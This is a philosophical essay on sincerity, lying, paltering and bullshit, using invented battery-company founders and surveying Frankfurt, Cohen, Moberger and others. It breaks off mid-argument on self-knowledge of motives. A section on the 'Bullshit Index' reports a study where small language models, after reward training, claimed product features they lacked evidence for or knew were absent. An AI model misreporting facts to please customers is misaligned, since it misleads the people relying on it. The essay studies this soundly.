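# Can a Sincere Speaker Deceive? Sincerity, Hidden Motives, Lying and Bullshit

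## What do sincerity, lying, misleading and deceiving mean?

Sincerity, in the ordinary sense, is a match between what a speaker expresses and the speaker's state of mind. Someone who says a bridge is safe, and thinks it is, speaks sincerely even if the bridge is unsafe. People most often appeal to sincerity to defend someone. When a minister's claim about enemy weapons turns out to be false, or an inventor's machine never works, supporters reply that the minister or the inventor really believed what they said. Most philosophers who write about lying would agree that such a person did not lie. Whether that person might still have deceived an audience, and about what, is a harder question, and philosophers, psychologists and courts answer it differently. Some of their disagreement is only about words, since "lie", "deceive" and "mislead" overlap in everyday speech and writers define them differently.

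An invented example helps to distinguish them. The founder of a battery company tells a room of investors, "Our battery will last ten years." Investors who trust her will believe at least four things: that the battery will last ten years, that she thinks it will, that she has grounds for the figure (most likely a test of the battery), and that her aim is to inform them. If she opened with slides about carbon emissions, they will also believe that she wants to help the climate.

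Her sentence mentions only the battery, and the belief about her mind comes from her asserting it. James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) describes an account of asserting that Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan proposed in 1977. On this account, a speaker asserts something when she states it under conditions that she believes entitle the listener to think she accepts it herself. The belief about her grounds arises in a similar way. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, G. E. Moore and others argued that a person who asserts something represents herself as knowing it, even if she never mentions knowledge. Knowing takes more than believing, and for a ten-year lifespan investors will expect test results or something about as good. Her aim is the least closely tied to the sentence. Investors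 infer it from the slides, the company's name and the story of why she left her old job, so she could give them a false belief about it without saying anything false.

### Lying

Mahon's entry gives the traditional definition of lying, which is to make a statement to another person, believing it to be false and intending that person to believe it is true. The statement can be in words or in another conventional sign, such as Morse code or a nod, but the speaker must make one, so a founder who merely lets investors go on thinking something false has not lied. The statement can be addressed to a general audience. The speaker also need not succeed, so a founder who tries to convince investors of a figure she believes is false has lied even if they don't believe her.

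The second condition concerns her belief, not the facts. Mahon illustrates it with Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta thinks the comrade is somewhere else, but by bad luck the guards find him in the cemetery. On the traditional definition, Ibbieta lied, although what he said was true.

Some philosophers think a statement must also be false to be a lie. Thomas Carson imagines a fisherman who tells his father that he caught a very big fish, believing that he caught a small one. The lines had crossed, and the big fish was really his. Carson thinks the fisherman only attempted a lie. In most experiments, ordinary speakers have disagreed, though one result recounted in Viebahn's *What does it take to tell a lie?* at first suggested otherwise. Turri and Turri (2015) gave people a similar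 story, and more than 80 per cent called the speaker a liar. But when they offered a choice between "actually did lie" and "only thinks he lied", 90 per cent chose the second. Wiegmann and colleagues suspected that people chose it to report that the statement had turned out true. They reworded both options to mention this, and a clear majority then answered that the speaker had lied. The linguists Coleman and Kay had found something similar in 1981, when they compared people's reactions to short stories that differed in a few elements. According to hellog (2016), a Japanese blog on the history of English that quotes their finding, people's judgement that something is a lie depends most on whether the speaker thinks it false, then on the intention to deceive, and least on whether it is actually false.

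The belief condition is hard to apply to founders because belief comes in degrees. Few people who forecast a ten-year lifespan are certain that it is right or that it is wrong. If a founder gives it one chance in three, Carson would count her as a liar, because his view requires only that she thinks the statement is probably false or does not believe it. Seana Shiffrin holds that people with no opinion either way lie if they assert something without qualification. On the traditional definition, a founder with no opinion has not lied, though she may have done something just as bad.

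Of the proposed conditions for lying, philosophers dispute the intention to deceive most. In Carson's best-known counterexample, a student caught cheating knows that the dean has proof but punishes only those who confess. The student says "I did not cheat" and expects nobody to believe it. This looks like a lie, yet the student doesn't seem to be trying to make anyone believe something false. Ishani Maitra replies that the student is only going through the motions of asserting. Jennifer Lackey replies that he is being deceptive, because he withholds the confession the dean needs.

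Krstić and Wiegmann tested a stranger case on ordinary speakers. A murderer is hiding in Pinocchio's house, and Pinocchio tells the police that the murderer isn't there, knowing that they know his nose grows when he lies. Clear majorities judged that Pinocchio lied and that he did not mean to deceive the police. This is decent evidence that the everyday concept of lying does not strictly require an intent to deceive, though the story is very remote from ordinary talk.

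This dispute matters little in the founder's case, because she wants the investors' money and will get it only if they believe her. Both camps' definitions require that the speaker disbelieve, or at least not believe, what she asserts. So if the founder believes her ten-year claim about the battery, she has not lied, and her sincerity is a good defence against that charge.

### Deceiving and misleading

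Philosophers call "deceive" a success verb because deceiving someone requires that they end up with a false belief, whereas a person can lie without being believed. On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. This can be done without making a statement. In Kant's example, a man packs his bags as though for a journey to catch a thief. An unmarried person can also deceive by wearing a wedding ring.

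Deception can be about the facts or about what the speaker believes. Ibbieta did not deceive the guards about where his comrade was, because they ended up with a true belief about it, but if they trusted him, he deceived them about what he himself thought. Likewise, if a founder expects four years but tells her investors ten, and ten turns out to be right, she has deceived them about what she believed but not about the battery. Chisholm and Feehan think the special wrong of lying lies in this deception about the speaker's own mind, because the liar gets his victim "to place his faith in him" and then breaks that faith, which other deceivers need not do. Mahon, in *Contemporary Approaches to the Philosophy of Lying*, illustrates their view with John Profumo, the British war minister who told the House of Commons in 1963 that there was "no impropriety whatsoever" in his acquaintance with Christine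 Keeler, although he had had an affair with her.

Several writers have loosened the traditional definition of deceiving. One change removes the requirement that the deceiver think the belief false. On this view, Michael deceives Gertrude if he convinces her that a bridge is sound when he has no idea whether it is, and the bridge is in fact unsound. Another change also counts a person as a deceiver if they sustain a false belief that the victim already had and would otherwise have lost.

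The largest dispute is over whether someone can deceive by accident. Steffi tells Paul that there is a talk on "Lewis and the Christians" on Friday. She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Chisholm and Feehan would say that Steffi has deceived him without intending to, a possibility that needs its own argument. Carson, Jennifer Saul and many others say that deceiving is always intentional and that Steffi has only misled him. Brown and de Barra (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication*, also hold that people can mislead by accident but deceive only on purpose. Viebahn uses "misleading" only for deliberate cases. The broad use of "misleading" is more convenient because it describes what happened to the audience before settling what the speaker intended.

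### Paltering

Coleman and Kay also wrote the story that philosophers now use to show how someone can deceive by telling the truth. John and Mary are dating, and Valentino is Mary's former boyfriend. John asks Mary whether she has seen Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, and she also had a date with him the night before. Mary's answer is true and she believes it, so on the traditional definition she has not lied. But she has tried to make John believe that she has not seen Valentino, and if he does believe it, she has deceived him.

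This is paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression on purpose. In *Paltering*, Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009) say that a lie "in its full glory" has an intention to deceive, words that are literally false, and a listener who ends up misinformed. If the speaker doesn't intend to deceive, the false statement is an honest misstatement. They put George W. Bush's claims about Iraqi weapons in that class because he probably did not know there were none. A palter has the other two elements of a lie, but its words are not literally false. For example, one of the two men makes furniture, and when a visitor praises a desk he bought in a shop, he can palter by saying "thank you". Mahon objects to the requirement that the listener be taken in, since Mary palters even if John sees through her.

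Ordinary speakers distinguish lying from misleading with true statements less firmly than philosophers do. Viebahn describes a study in which Weissman and Terkourafi showed people fifteen stories whose speakers implied something they did not believe, and people classed the speaker as lying in only two. Wiegmann later reran the stories with one change, stating outright that the speaker meant the listener to form the false belief, and people's ratings fell on the "lie" side in nine of the fifteen.

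Palterers seem to take great comfort in the truth of their words. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2014) asked 65 managers on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School about paltering. They explained it with a case much like the battery founder's, in which a seller who expects flat sales next year says only that sales have grown consistently for ten years. About two-thirds of the managers said that they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, and 80 per cent thought of it as honest when they did. The sample is small, and people who take an advanced negotiation course are not typical. Still, a person can mislead on purpose and sincerely regard herself as honest.

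A palter can also leave a listener believing the opposite of the truth. Allenbach and Zeckhauser (2026), in *The Shaping of Information Flow in Law and Life*, imagine a house seller who reports in detail that a cup of water once came through the basement wall, since repaired, but omits that the same storm opened a leak in the roof, which nobody has repaired. They also describe choosing not to gather evidence, using the example of a clean-energy start-up that is bidding for a city contract and could first run a pilot. If a rival can obtain the results under public-records law, the firm's expected payoff is 112 with the pilot and 125 without it, so it skips the pilot and bids anyway. If the results stay private, its expected payoff with the pilot is 128, and it runs the pilot. The firm skips the pilot to keep the results from a competitor, but a founder could skip a test to avoid a bad result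 that might put off her investors, and so go on believing in her ten years with no result to challenge that belief.

### Six founders

Six different people could say the same sentence. The honest founder ran proper tests, and her battery lasts ten years. The honestly mistaken founder ran the same tests, but her equipment had a fault she could not have spotted, and her battery lasts only six years. The liar wants the money, and her results point to a battery life of four years.

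The palterer believes the battery will last ten years because the chemistry suggests it, and she is right. But she adds that the battery "has been in our laboratory for three years", knowing that investors will take this to mean three years of lifetime tests, when her team spent the time on charging speed. The founder who is indifferent to truth chose ten years because it sounded good and never wondered whether it was true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" as a technical term for such talk. The self-deceived founder saw poor results and explained them away one at a time because she could not face losing the company. She now believes that the battery will last ten years and that she is doing it all for the climate.

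| Founder | The battery will last ten years | She believes it | She has good grounds | She aims to inform investors and help the climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and right | True | True | True | True |
| Honestly mistaken | False; she does not know | True | True | True |
| Liar | False; she knows | False; she knows | False; she knows | False; she knows |
| Palterer | True | True | False; she knows | False; she knows |
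| Indifferent to truth | True or false; she does not know | False; she knows | False; she knows | False; she knows |
| Self-deceived | False; she does not know | True | False; she does not know | False; she does not know |

A few cells in the table are oversimplified. The liar may care deeply about the climate and think the lie worth telling for its sake, but she is not trying to inform anyone. The indifferent founder may never have noticed her own indifference. Theories of sincerity differ on whether a speaker's words must match what she consciously thinks or what actually motivates her, so they differ on whether the self-deceived founder is sincere about her motives. She also shows how one person can have two habits that Brown and de Barra distinguish. Wishful thinking is believing something on too little evidence because the belief is pleasant or useful to have. Wishful speaking is asserting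 something on too little evidence because it is useful that others believe it.

Four of the six founders really believe what they say about the battery: the honest one, the mistaken one, the palterer and the self-deceived one. An investor who could confirm that a founder believed her claim would therefore rule out only the liar and the indifferent founder. Her sincerity means the investor is right about what she believes, but it doesn't show that the battery will last, that anyone has tested it, or that her aims are what she says they are. If she is wrong about her own grounds or aims and has never noticed, has she deceived the people who trusted her?

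## What does a bullshitter misrepresent, and can sincere people talk bullshit?

The founder who is indifferent to truth is the hardest of the six to accuse of anything definite. She said the battery would last ten years because it sounded good. On the traditional definition she has not lied, and if the battery does last ten years, her investors have no false belief about it. They would still feel cheated if they found out how she chose the figure. Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* (1986, published as a book in 2005) argues that such a speaker gives a false impression of what she is doing when she speaks. A speaker can do this whether or not she believes her claim, so the essay bears directly on the defence that someone "really believed it". Much of the later writing on bullshit tries to correct the essay.

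### Humbug on the Fourth of July

Frankfurt starts from the philosopher Max Black's definition of humbug, a politer word for nearly the same thing as bullshit. Black defines humbug as "deceptive misrepresentation, short of lying" of one's own thoughts, feelings or attitudes, especially by "pretentious word or deed". Frankfurt takes "deceptive" to mean deliberate. If he is right, humbug, like lying, depends partly on the speaker's state of mind, so nobody can identify it from the words alone.

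To explain Black's phrase "short of lying", Frankfurt imagines a man who says he has twenty dollars in his pocket when he knows he doesn't. If the lie works, the listener is wrong about both the money and what the man believes. But the man stated nothing about his own beliefs, so one can plausibly say that he misrepresented his mind without lying about it. As Frankfurt reads Black, the main purpose of humbug is to give a false impression of one's mind.

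Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about "our great and blessed country" and about Founding Fathers whom God guided in making a new beginning for mankind. The orator wants the crowd to think he is a patriot with deep feelings, proud of his country and humble before God. He isn't trying to deceive anyone about American history, and he hardly cares what the crowd thinks about the Founders or God's part in their work.

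Black's definition fits the orator well, but Frankfurt thinks it misses what is essential to bullshit, which he looks for in a story about Ludwig Wittgenstein.

### The run-over dog

Wittgenstein visited his Russian teacher, Fania Pascal, after she had her tonsils out. She croaked that she felt like a run-over dog. He was disgusted and told her, "You don't know what a dog that has been run over feels like." Frankfurt allows that Wittgenstein may have been joking or, if he was serious, absurd. For the sake of argument, Frankfurt takes the rebuke seriously and asks what Wittgenstein could have objected to.

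Pascal hadn't lied, because she did feel bad. But all she knew about how a run-over dog feels was that it feels bad, so her comparison was far more specific than her knowledge. She either made it up or repeated a phrase without thinking. Wittgenstein took her to be describing her condition without caring whether the description was true. Frankfurt calls this "indifference to how things really are" and regards it as the essence of bullshit.

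Indifference to the truth is harmless if everyone knows about it. In a bull session, friends try out opinions on religion, politics or sex to see how it feels to say them, and nobody assumes that anyone is committed to them. A bullshitter speaks just as freely but passes for someone who is trying to get things right. What a bullshitter says can still be true. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing and is wrong only because of how it was made.

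Frankfurt concludes that a bullshitter need not deceive anyone about the facts, or about his own beliefs about them. The bullshitter's one distinctive feature is that "he misrepresents what he is up to". Liars also pose as people trying to communicate the truth, but a liar hides his attempt to steer the listener away from the truth, which requires him to pay attention to what is true, while a bullshitter hides that he has no real interest in whether his statements are true. Frankfurt thinks this makes bullshit "a greater enemy of the truth" than lies, since a person who talks this way for long enough may lose the habit of paying attention to how things are.

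### Believing every sentence

A founder could believe her battery will last ten years and still fit this description. Frankfurt says that Pascal's remark was "grounded neither in a belief that it is true" nor in a belief that it was false, and a speaker can have a belief without grounding her words in it. Suppose the founder believes in the ten years when she thinks about it, but she puts ten on the slide because a rival has promised nine. If she had believed the battery would last seven years, the slide would still say ten, so her belief has no influence on what she tells investors. The New Republic's review of Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* applies the same test when it says a president was bullshitting if he would have said the same thing had it been false.

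The orator can also believe what he says. Reitsma (2025), in *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation*, imagines an orator who idly believes that God founded the United States as a beacon to the world, but doesn't particularly care about God or America. She uses a claim she believes to pass herself off as a deep-thinking patriot.

Easwaran (2023), in *Bullshit activities*, sorts speakers by their main intention and reaches a similar result. An honest speaker believes what she says and mainly intends her listeners to believe it because they trust her honesty. A liar has the same intention but thinks the statement is false. Everyone else is bullshitting, including people who mainly want something other than belief, such as admiration, and people who want listeners to believe a claim on which they have no view themselves. So a speaker who recites statistical jargon to intimidate an audience is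 bullshitting even if every word is correct. A moderate partisan who parrots the party line without a settled view is also bullshitting, but a die-hard colleague who believes the entire line and wants to convert a voter is not.

Easwaran would therefore say that the founder with the rival is not bullshitting, provided that she believes the ten-year figure and mainly wants investors to believe it too. Frankfurt seems committed to saying that she is, because her motive for choosing the number had nothing to do with the battery. Investors have reason to side with Frankfurt, because they can learn nothing about the chemistry from a figure that would have been ten whatever the chemistry was.

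But having selfish reasons for speaking does not by itself make someone a bullshitter. Cova (2024), in *What's Wrong with Bullshit*, describes a scientist who wants a Nobel Prize more than he wants the truth. He knows his theories must be true to win it, so he examines his evidence carefully and revises his theories to fit. His motive is vanity, but he would change his claims if the evidence changed, and it would be very strange to say that he bullshits his colleagues whenever he presents his results.

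### Does the bullshitter have to know?

Frankfurt writes that the bullshitter necessarily attempts to deceive people about his enterprise. According to *The Wrong of Bullshit* (*Social Epistemology*, 2023), this means nobody can bullshit without knowing it, since nobody can try to hide something they haven't noticed. But if years of bullshitting destroy a person's grip on the facts, as Frankfurt fears, they may also destroy his ability to notice that he has stopped caring about them. He could then no longer try to hide his indifference, and the most hardened bullshitters would not count as bullshitters. The article compares this to excusing drunk drivers because they have been heavy drinkers for years.

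Two of Frankfurt's examples do not fit the strict reading. Pascal spoke mindlessly and wasn't hiding anything, and the essay's closing remark, that sincerity itself is bullshit, is aimed at people who are earnestly trying to be true to themselves. Frankfurt seems to have had two ideas in mind. One is a strategy in which the speaker conceals how little the truth matters to him. The other is a way of talking in which the truth happens not to matter to the speaker, and the listener gets a false impression by assuming that it does. "Misrepresents" covers both ideas, but "attempts to deceive" covers only the strategy.

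The New Republic's reviewer adopts the strategic reading and concludes that the bullshitter is a liar "at the meta-level", because he must hide his indifference to the truth. "Liar" is too strong on the traditional definition, which requires a statement, because a bullshitter seldom says that he cares about the truth and instead lets his listeners assume it. "Deceiver" would be accurate as long as he knows what he is doing.

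Easwaran avoids this difficulty. Bullshitting still depends on the speaker's state of mind, as lying does, but the speaker need not be aware of it, "since we are not always perfectly aware of our states of mind". Easwaran's definition doesn't require the speaker to hide anything. An orator might honestly suppose that he is there to teach the crowd history when he mainly wants applause. This reading is better than the strict one because people can't escape the charge of bullshitting by never examining themselves. But it makes bullshit harder to establish, since asking the speaker what she was trying to do no longer settles the matter, even if she answers candidly.

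### Bullshitters who keep to the truth

Thomas Carson objects to Frankfurt's account that some bullshitters care a good deal about truth. In a case that Cova quotes, a voter or journalist asks a politician whether she would nominate Supreme Court judges who support *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that gave Americans a constitutional right to abortion. The politician opposes abortion but doesn't want to lose voters who disagree with her. She replies that many factors matter, that the Court is a central pillar of democracy, and that she would choose someone with an outstanding legal mind who follows the Constitution as written. She takes care to say nothing false, because she doesn't want anyone to catch her out on television. Her answer certainly sounds like bullshit. If it is, then indifference to the truth of one's statements cannot be the essence of bullshit.

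The politician does, however, misrepresent what she is doing, because she talks as though she were answering the question when she is avoiding it. Frankfurt's orator is both indifferent to the truth and misrepresenting what he is doing, but only the second part of Frankfurt's account fits Carson's politician. Andreas Stokke and Don Fallis have tried to save the first part by changing what bullshitters are indifferent to. On their view, bullshitters don't care whether they are giving a true or a false answer, judged by their own evidence, to the question under discussion, and this description fits the politician.

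That account doesn't cover Cova's examples, which do answer the question. A restaurant menu offers a "tasty fisherman's hodgepodge on a bed of finely crushed puree", which is fish and potatoes. A student who spent two months typing survey answers into a spreadsheet writes on a CV that they were responsible for data management. Both writers chose their words with the facts in mind, and a practised reader can work out what the words refer to. Cova therefore defines bullshit without reference to the author's state of mind. On this proposal, a claim is bullshit if it looks like an interesting contribution to some inquiry but a minimally competent person who looked more closely would find it much less interesting.

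Reitsma still considers the speaker's state of mind but looks for deceptive insinuation instead of indifference. In Reitsma's example, three people make a television advertisement for a weight-loss pill that nobody has proved safe or effective. The advertisement is designed to make viewers think scientists have approved the pill, without stating it. Ed knows that the impression is false, and he lies when someone asks him directly whether the pill has met scientific standards. Winnie also knows, but nobody asks her, so she never lies. Edwina has worked tirelessly on every word and image but has never thought about whether the pill is safe. Reitsma counts all three as bullshitters, whereas a strict reading of Frankfurt would count only Edwina.

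Reitsma also denies that bullshit must be about the speaker. Parents can bullshit about their disappointing children by acting as though the children were highly accomplished, and Winnie is bullshitting about the pill as well as her own seriousness. This seems right, though it brings bullshit very close to paltering. The main difference is that a palterer's words are true, while an insinuator's may be true or invented.

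Edwina's indifference is also limited to certain topics. She may be an expert on German poetry or constitutional law, and to sell the pill she has to know a great deal about what her audience will believe. Reitsma thinks this counts against Frankfurt's fear that bullshitters lose their grasp of the truth in general. It also means that a founder can be scrupulous about her chemistry and still bullshit about her forecasts. Reitsma adds that a direct question tends to end this kind of indifference. If someone asks Edwina whether she has made sure the pill is safe, she will probably notice that she hasn't read a single study, and must then confess, lie or knowingly go on insinuating.

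### Caring about truth and taking care over it

Edwina doesn't care whether the pill works, but a sincere believer in it would care very much. Moberger (2020) argues in *Bullshit, Pseudoscience and Pseudophilosophy* that such believers can produce bullshit too, as some astrologers do. Some astrologers are charlatans, but others sincerely want their claims to be true and may even care about evidence, although their evidence consists of cherry-picked anecdotes. Moberger holds that their astrology is still bullshit, because a person can care whether her statements are true without being careful about whether they are. On this view, bullshit comes from a blameworthy lack of conscientiousness about what is true, and a bullshitter can, and often does, believe what she says.

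Moberger includes blame in the definition to exclude an actor speaking lines and a person rambling in acute psychosis. Nearly everyone is careless at times, so the definition also needs a threshold, though Moberger doesn't think anyone can state it precisely. A useful sign of bullshit is that fallacies such as cherry-picking or false dilemmas occur systematically rather than occasionally. Whether a belief is bullshit therefore depends on how a person came to accept it. The belief that the Earth is flat was presumably rational in prehistoric times and is bullshit today. If members of a self-help cult dogmatically accepted a health claim that professionals accept on good grounds, it would be bullshit only among the members.

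Moberger grants that, in everyday usage, "bullshitting" may imply indifference to truth even if "bullshit" does not. A sincere astrologer would then produce bullshit without bullshitting anyone.

Briciu (2021), in *Bullshit, trust, and evidence*, reaches a similar view by asking what listeners are entitled to expect. Paul Grice held that people in conversation rely on one another to follow certain maxims, including not to say what they believe to be false and not to say things for which they lack adequate evidence. Briciu identifies bullshit with careless breaches of the second maxim. In a case from Stokke, Lisa is looking forward to a fishing trip to a lake she knows nothing about. When a friend hopes that the fishing is good there, she gets carried away and exclaims that it is outstanding. In a case from Michael Wreen, a man works for years on a system for beating casinos and tours the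 country lecturing about it. He sincerely believes the system is flawless, but it is full of silly errors. Briciu says that both Lisa and the lecturer are talking bullshit.

Briciu distinguishes indifference, which is an attitude, from carelessness, which is failing to take care of something one ought to. A person can be careless in this sense while trying hard, so the lecturer may be careless despite years of study. Much then depends on who decides what evidence is adequate. The linguist Marta Dynel leaves this to the speaker, so on her reading no sincere crank ever breaks the maxim. Briciu says that what counts as adequate varies with the subject and the setting. A report in a reliable newspaper is adequate evidence for an account of a quarrel between two parties, but anyone judging a scientific hypothesis has to meet the standards of that science.

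In Briciu's terms, the lecturer misleads his audience without deceiving them, since Briciu takes deceiving to be intentional. Charlatans deceive their audiences about what they are doing. Their honest disciples don't, but they are still at fault, because they lead people to rely on them and are not reliable.

Cova objects to accounts of this kind with the case of John, who trusts television documentaries. If John repeats a documentary's claim that homeopathy can cure cancer, he is talking bullshit. If the documentary says instead that homeopathy doesn't work and he repeats that, he seems not to be, although he has taken the same care in both cases. Most people check most claims about as little as John does before passing them on, so these accounts would also turn most of what people say into bullshit. Moberger could reply that trusting documentaries is a reasonable habit and that John is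 not to blame in either case. This reply is consistent, but it implies that John's claim about curing cancer isn't bullshit when he makes it, which many people would find hard to accept.

Still, Moberger and Briciu draw a distinction that a test of sincerity would not. The honestly mistaken founder and the self-deceived founder both believe their ten-year claims, and both are wrong, but only the self-deceived founder took too little care, because she explained away her poor results.

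### Texts that nobody can make clear

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen, in *Deeper into Bullshit*, thinks Frankfurt should have focused on people's words rather than their state of mind. The *Oxford English Dictionary* defines bullshit in one sense as "trivial or insincere talk", which is roughly Frankfurt's subject, and in another as "nonsense, rubbish", which describes what someone says or writes. People can produce rubbish in any state of mind. An honest person may read bullshit by a writer who was indifferent to truth, believe it, and repeat it. She then utters bullshit without disregarding truth herself.

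Cohen had academic writing in mind. According to Cova, Cohen drew on his experience with French Marxists of the school of Louis Althusser, some of whom he considered honest thinkers. Their theses often had two interpretations, one true but uninteresting and the other interesting but obviously false, and a reader who didn't separate them would think the thesis was both interesting and true. Cohen calls the defect "unclarifiable unclarity". A text has it if it is obscure and any successful attempt to make it clear produces something nobody would recognise as a version of the original. He adds that a text must also lack suggestiveness, so that good poetry doesn't count as bullshit.

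Cohen declines to define clarity, but he gives a test for its absence, which he owes to Arthur J. Brown. The test is to add a "not" to a statement, or take one out, and see whether the statement becomes any more or less plausible. If it doesn't, the reader has not grasped what the statement says. The founder's claim that her battery "will last ten years" passes, since investors would leave if she said it would not. Suppose she had said instead that her battery "reimagines the relationship between energy and time". Nobody could say whether that is more or less plausible than its negation, yet she might have said it with complete conviction.

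Briciu objects that only nonsensical sentences satisfy the test, so that Cohen's kind of bullshit is just nonsense. The test may also be too broad, since the sentence "the number of stars in the galaxy is even" is clear but as plausible as its negation.

Frankfurt replied to Cohen in a piece that is now the postscript to his book. Prospect reports that he asked what counts as clear, and said that Cohen, by refusing to define it, was "hoist by [his] own petard". He also asked how great and how consistent the unclarity has to be. According to Briciu, he showed that many of Cohen's examples can be put clearly, although they often turn out to be trite. This is a strong objection to those examples, since a text that someone can make clear is not unclarifiable. His demand for a definition is weaker, because he himself warned that any strict definition of bullshit would be somewhat arbitrary. Cohen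 came to think that he and Frankfurt were describing different things, and Frankfurt said he did not doubt that there was more than one kind of bullshit, so they hardly disagreed about whether both kinds could exist.

Some psychologists have used an idea closer to Cohen's. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues asked people to judge grand-sounding sentences that computer programs, including one that imitates the spiritual author Deepak Chopra, had put together at random. Chopra himself might care deeply whether what he says is true, as a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics points out, but his sincerity would not make the sentences any clearer.

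The accounts give different verdicts on two of the founders, both of whom say only that the battery will last ten years:

| Account | What makes something bullshit | Founder indifferent to truth | Self-deceived founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, strictly read | Hidden indifference to truth | Yes | No; she is hiding nothing on purpose |
| Easwaran | Wanting something other than belief, or having no view on the claim | Yes | No, if she mainly wants investors to believe her |
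| Reitsma | Deliberately insinuating something deceptive | Yes; she implies that she has grounds | No; she believes what she implies |
| Moberger, Briciu | Too little care over truth or evidence | Yes | Yes |
| Cohen | Unclarity that nobody can remove | No; the sentence is clear | No; the sentence is clear |
| Cova | A claim that shrinks on a closer look | Only if a basic check would deflate it | Only if a basic check would deflate it |

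Cohen and Cova have to treat the two founders alike, because they judge only the sentence and both women said the same one. The other accounts depend on facts about the speaker, which are hard to observe in people.

### The Bullshit Index

Researchers can measure something like a speaker's beliefs in language models, the programs behind chatbots. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses this to quantify Frankfurt's idea of indifference. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question about some fact and treat the probability it gives each answer as its belief. They then compare these beliefs with what the model claims when talking to a user. If the claims follow the beliefs, or reliably reverse them, the beliefs are guiding what the model says. If claims and beliefs are unrelated, the model is indifferent in Frankfurt's sense.

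The Bullshit Index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between a speaker's beliefs, given as probabilities from 0 to 1, and her claims, scored 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The correlation is r = √(q(1 − q)) × (T − F) / s, where T is her average belief in the statements she calls true, F is her average belief in those she calls false, s is the standard deviation of all her beliefs, and q is the share of statements she calls true.

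Here is an invented example with four statements about a battery and three speakers who have the same beliefs.

| Statement | Belief | Sincere speaker | Liar | Indifferent speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It lasts ten years | 0.9 | True | False | True |
| It works in frost | 0.8 | True | False | False |
| Heat ruins it | 0.2 | False | True | False |
| The casing can catch fire | 0.1 | False | True | True |
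| **Correlation r** | | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| **Bullshit Index** | | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

For the sincere speaker, the average beliefs are 0.85 and 0.15, which differ by 0.7. The standard deviation is about 0.354 and the last factor is 0.5, so r is 0.7 ÷ 0.354 × 0.5, or 0.99. The liar's r is −0.99. Both score close to zero on the index, as Frankfurt would expect, since both pay attention to what they take to be true. They differ only in the sign of r. A speaker who is honestly mistaken also scores low, because the index compares her words with her beliefs, not with the facts.

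Liang and colleagues tested two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of training that rewards a model for answers people rate highly, in this case answers that satisfied shoppers. The models played shop assistants in 3,600 scenarios. A customer wanted some feature, and the assistant had information that the cheapest product had it, that the product lacked it, or no information either way. After the training the index rose by 0.285. When Llama-3-8b had no information, it claimed the feature was there in 20.9 per cent of replies before training and 84.5 per cent after. When it had information that the feature was missing, the share rose from 11.8 to 67.9 per cent. In one scenario the customer needed an OLED television, and the assistant had no information on the panel type of two of the three sets. Before training it said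 so, but afterwards it suggested that those two might offer deeper blacks and more vibrant colours.

The models' measured beliefs changed much less than their claims did, so Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had become uncommitted to reporting the truth, not simply confused. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and the experiment shows what this kind of reward can do, not how current systems behave. The index also has trouble separating indifference from selective lying. If the sincere speaker in the table tells a single lie, that heat ruins the battery, her score rises from 0.01 to 0.35, although she knows the claim is false. A model that misreported only the facts that would disappoint a customer would likewise look partly indifferent.

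A human speaker can get a good score in a worse way, by deceiving herself. Suppose a founder's test results give a probability of 0.1 that her battery will last ten years, 0.2 that it will work in frost, 0.8 that it suffers in heat and 0.9 that it can catch fire. She needs the company to survive, and over the months this has changed her beliefs to the ones in the table. She then reports those beliefs faithfully. Her index is 0.01 and her correlation is 0.99, the same as the sincere speaker's. But the correlation between her claims and the test results is −0.99, the same as the liar's score.

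Liang and colleagues also measured how closely the models' claims followed the information they had received, and that association fell from 0.575 to 0.269 on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparing the founder's claims with a record of the results she received would expose her in the same way, without any need to know what she believed.

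## Can a sincere speaker be wrong about their own motives?

Test results can show that a founder's beliefs about her battery are wrong, but her motives leave no such record, so people usually ask her. Suppose she tells an interviewer, "I work only for the climate." She consciously believes it, has told herself so for years, and has no doubts in mind when she says it. But status drives her choices. Twice she has had to decide whether her batteries should go first into ferries, which would have saved more carbon, or into sports cars, which would have put her on magazine covers. Both times she chose the cars and found an argument about the climate to justify it. She would have chosen ferries if they had been the glamorous option.

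*On sincerity*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, describes a campaigner in the same position. He joins a campaign to save the whales mostly because campaigning is high status. Joining for that reason is not high status, so he tells himself that he did it for the whales. The founder has a similar incentive not to notice that she wants admiration, because people admire her for caring about the climate and would admire her much less for wanting their admiration.

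Philosophers disagree about whether such a person is sincere. Psychologists disagree about how often people are this wrong about themselves.

### Is the founder sincere?

Most philosophers hold a view that Eriksson (2009), in *Straight talk*, traces to John Searle. Each kind of speech act expresses a state of mind, and the act is sincere if the speaker has that state of mind. An assertion expresses a belief, a promise an intention, and thanks gratitude. If her answer to the interviewer, "I work only for the climate," is an assertion, it expresses a belief. She has that belief, so she is sincere, even though the belief is false. But suppose she raises a glass and cries "All for the climate!" Her toast expresses devotion, as a cheer expresses joy, and she largely lacks that devotion. On Searle's view the toast is insincere and the answer is sincere, though she was equally earnest both times.

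Eriksson uses exclamations to test this view. Michael wrongly believes that he likes cherries. When someone asks, he says "Cherries, yummy", trying his best to describe himself accurately. Sara likes vanilla ice cream but believes that she dislikes it, and she wants to sabotage the factories that make it. To get past guards who admit only ice-cream lovers, she says "Vanilla ice-cream, yummy". On Searle's view Michael is not sincere and Sara is, which seems the wrong way round.

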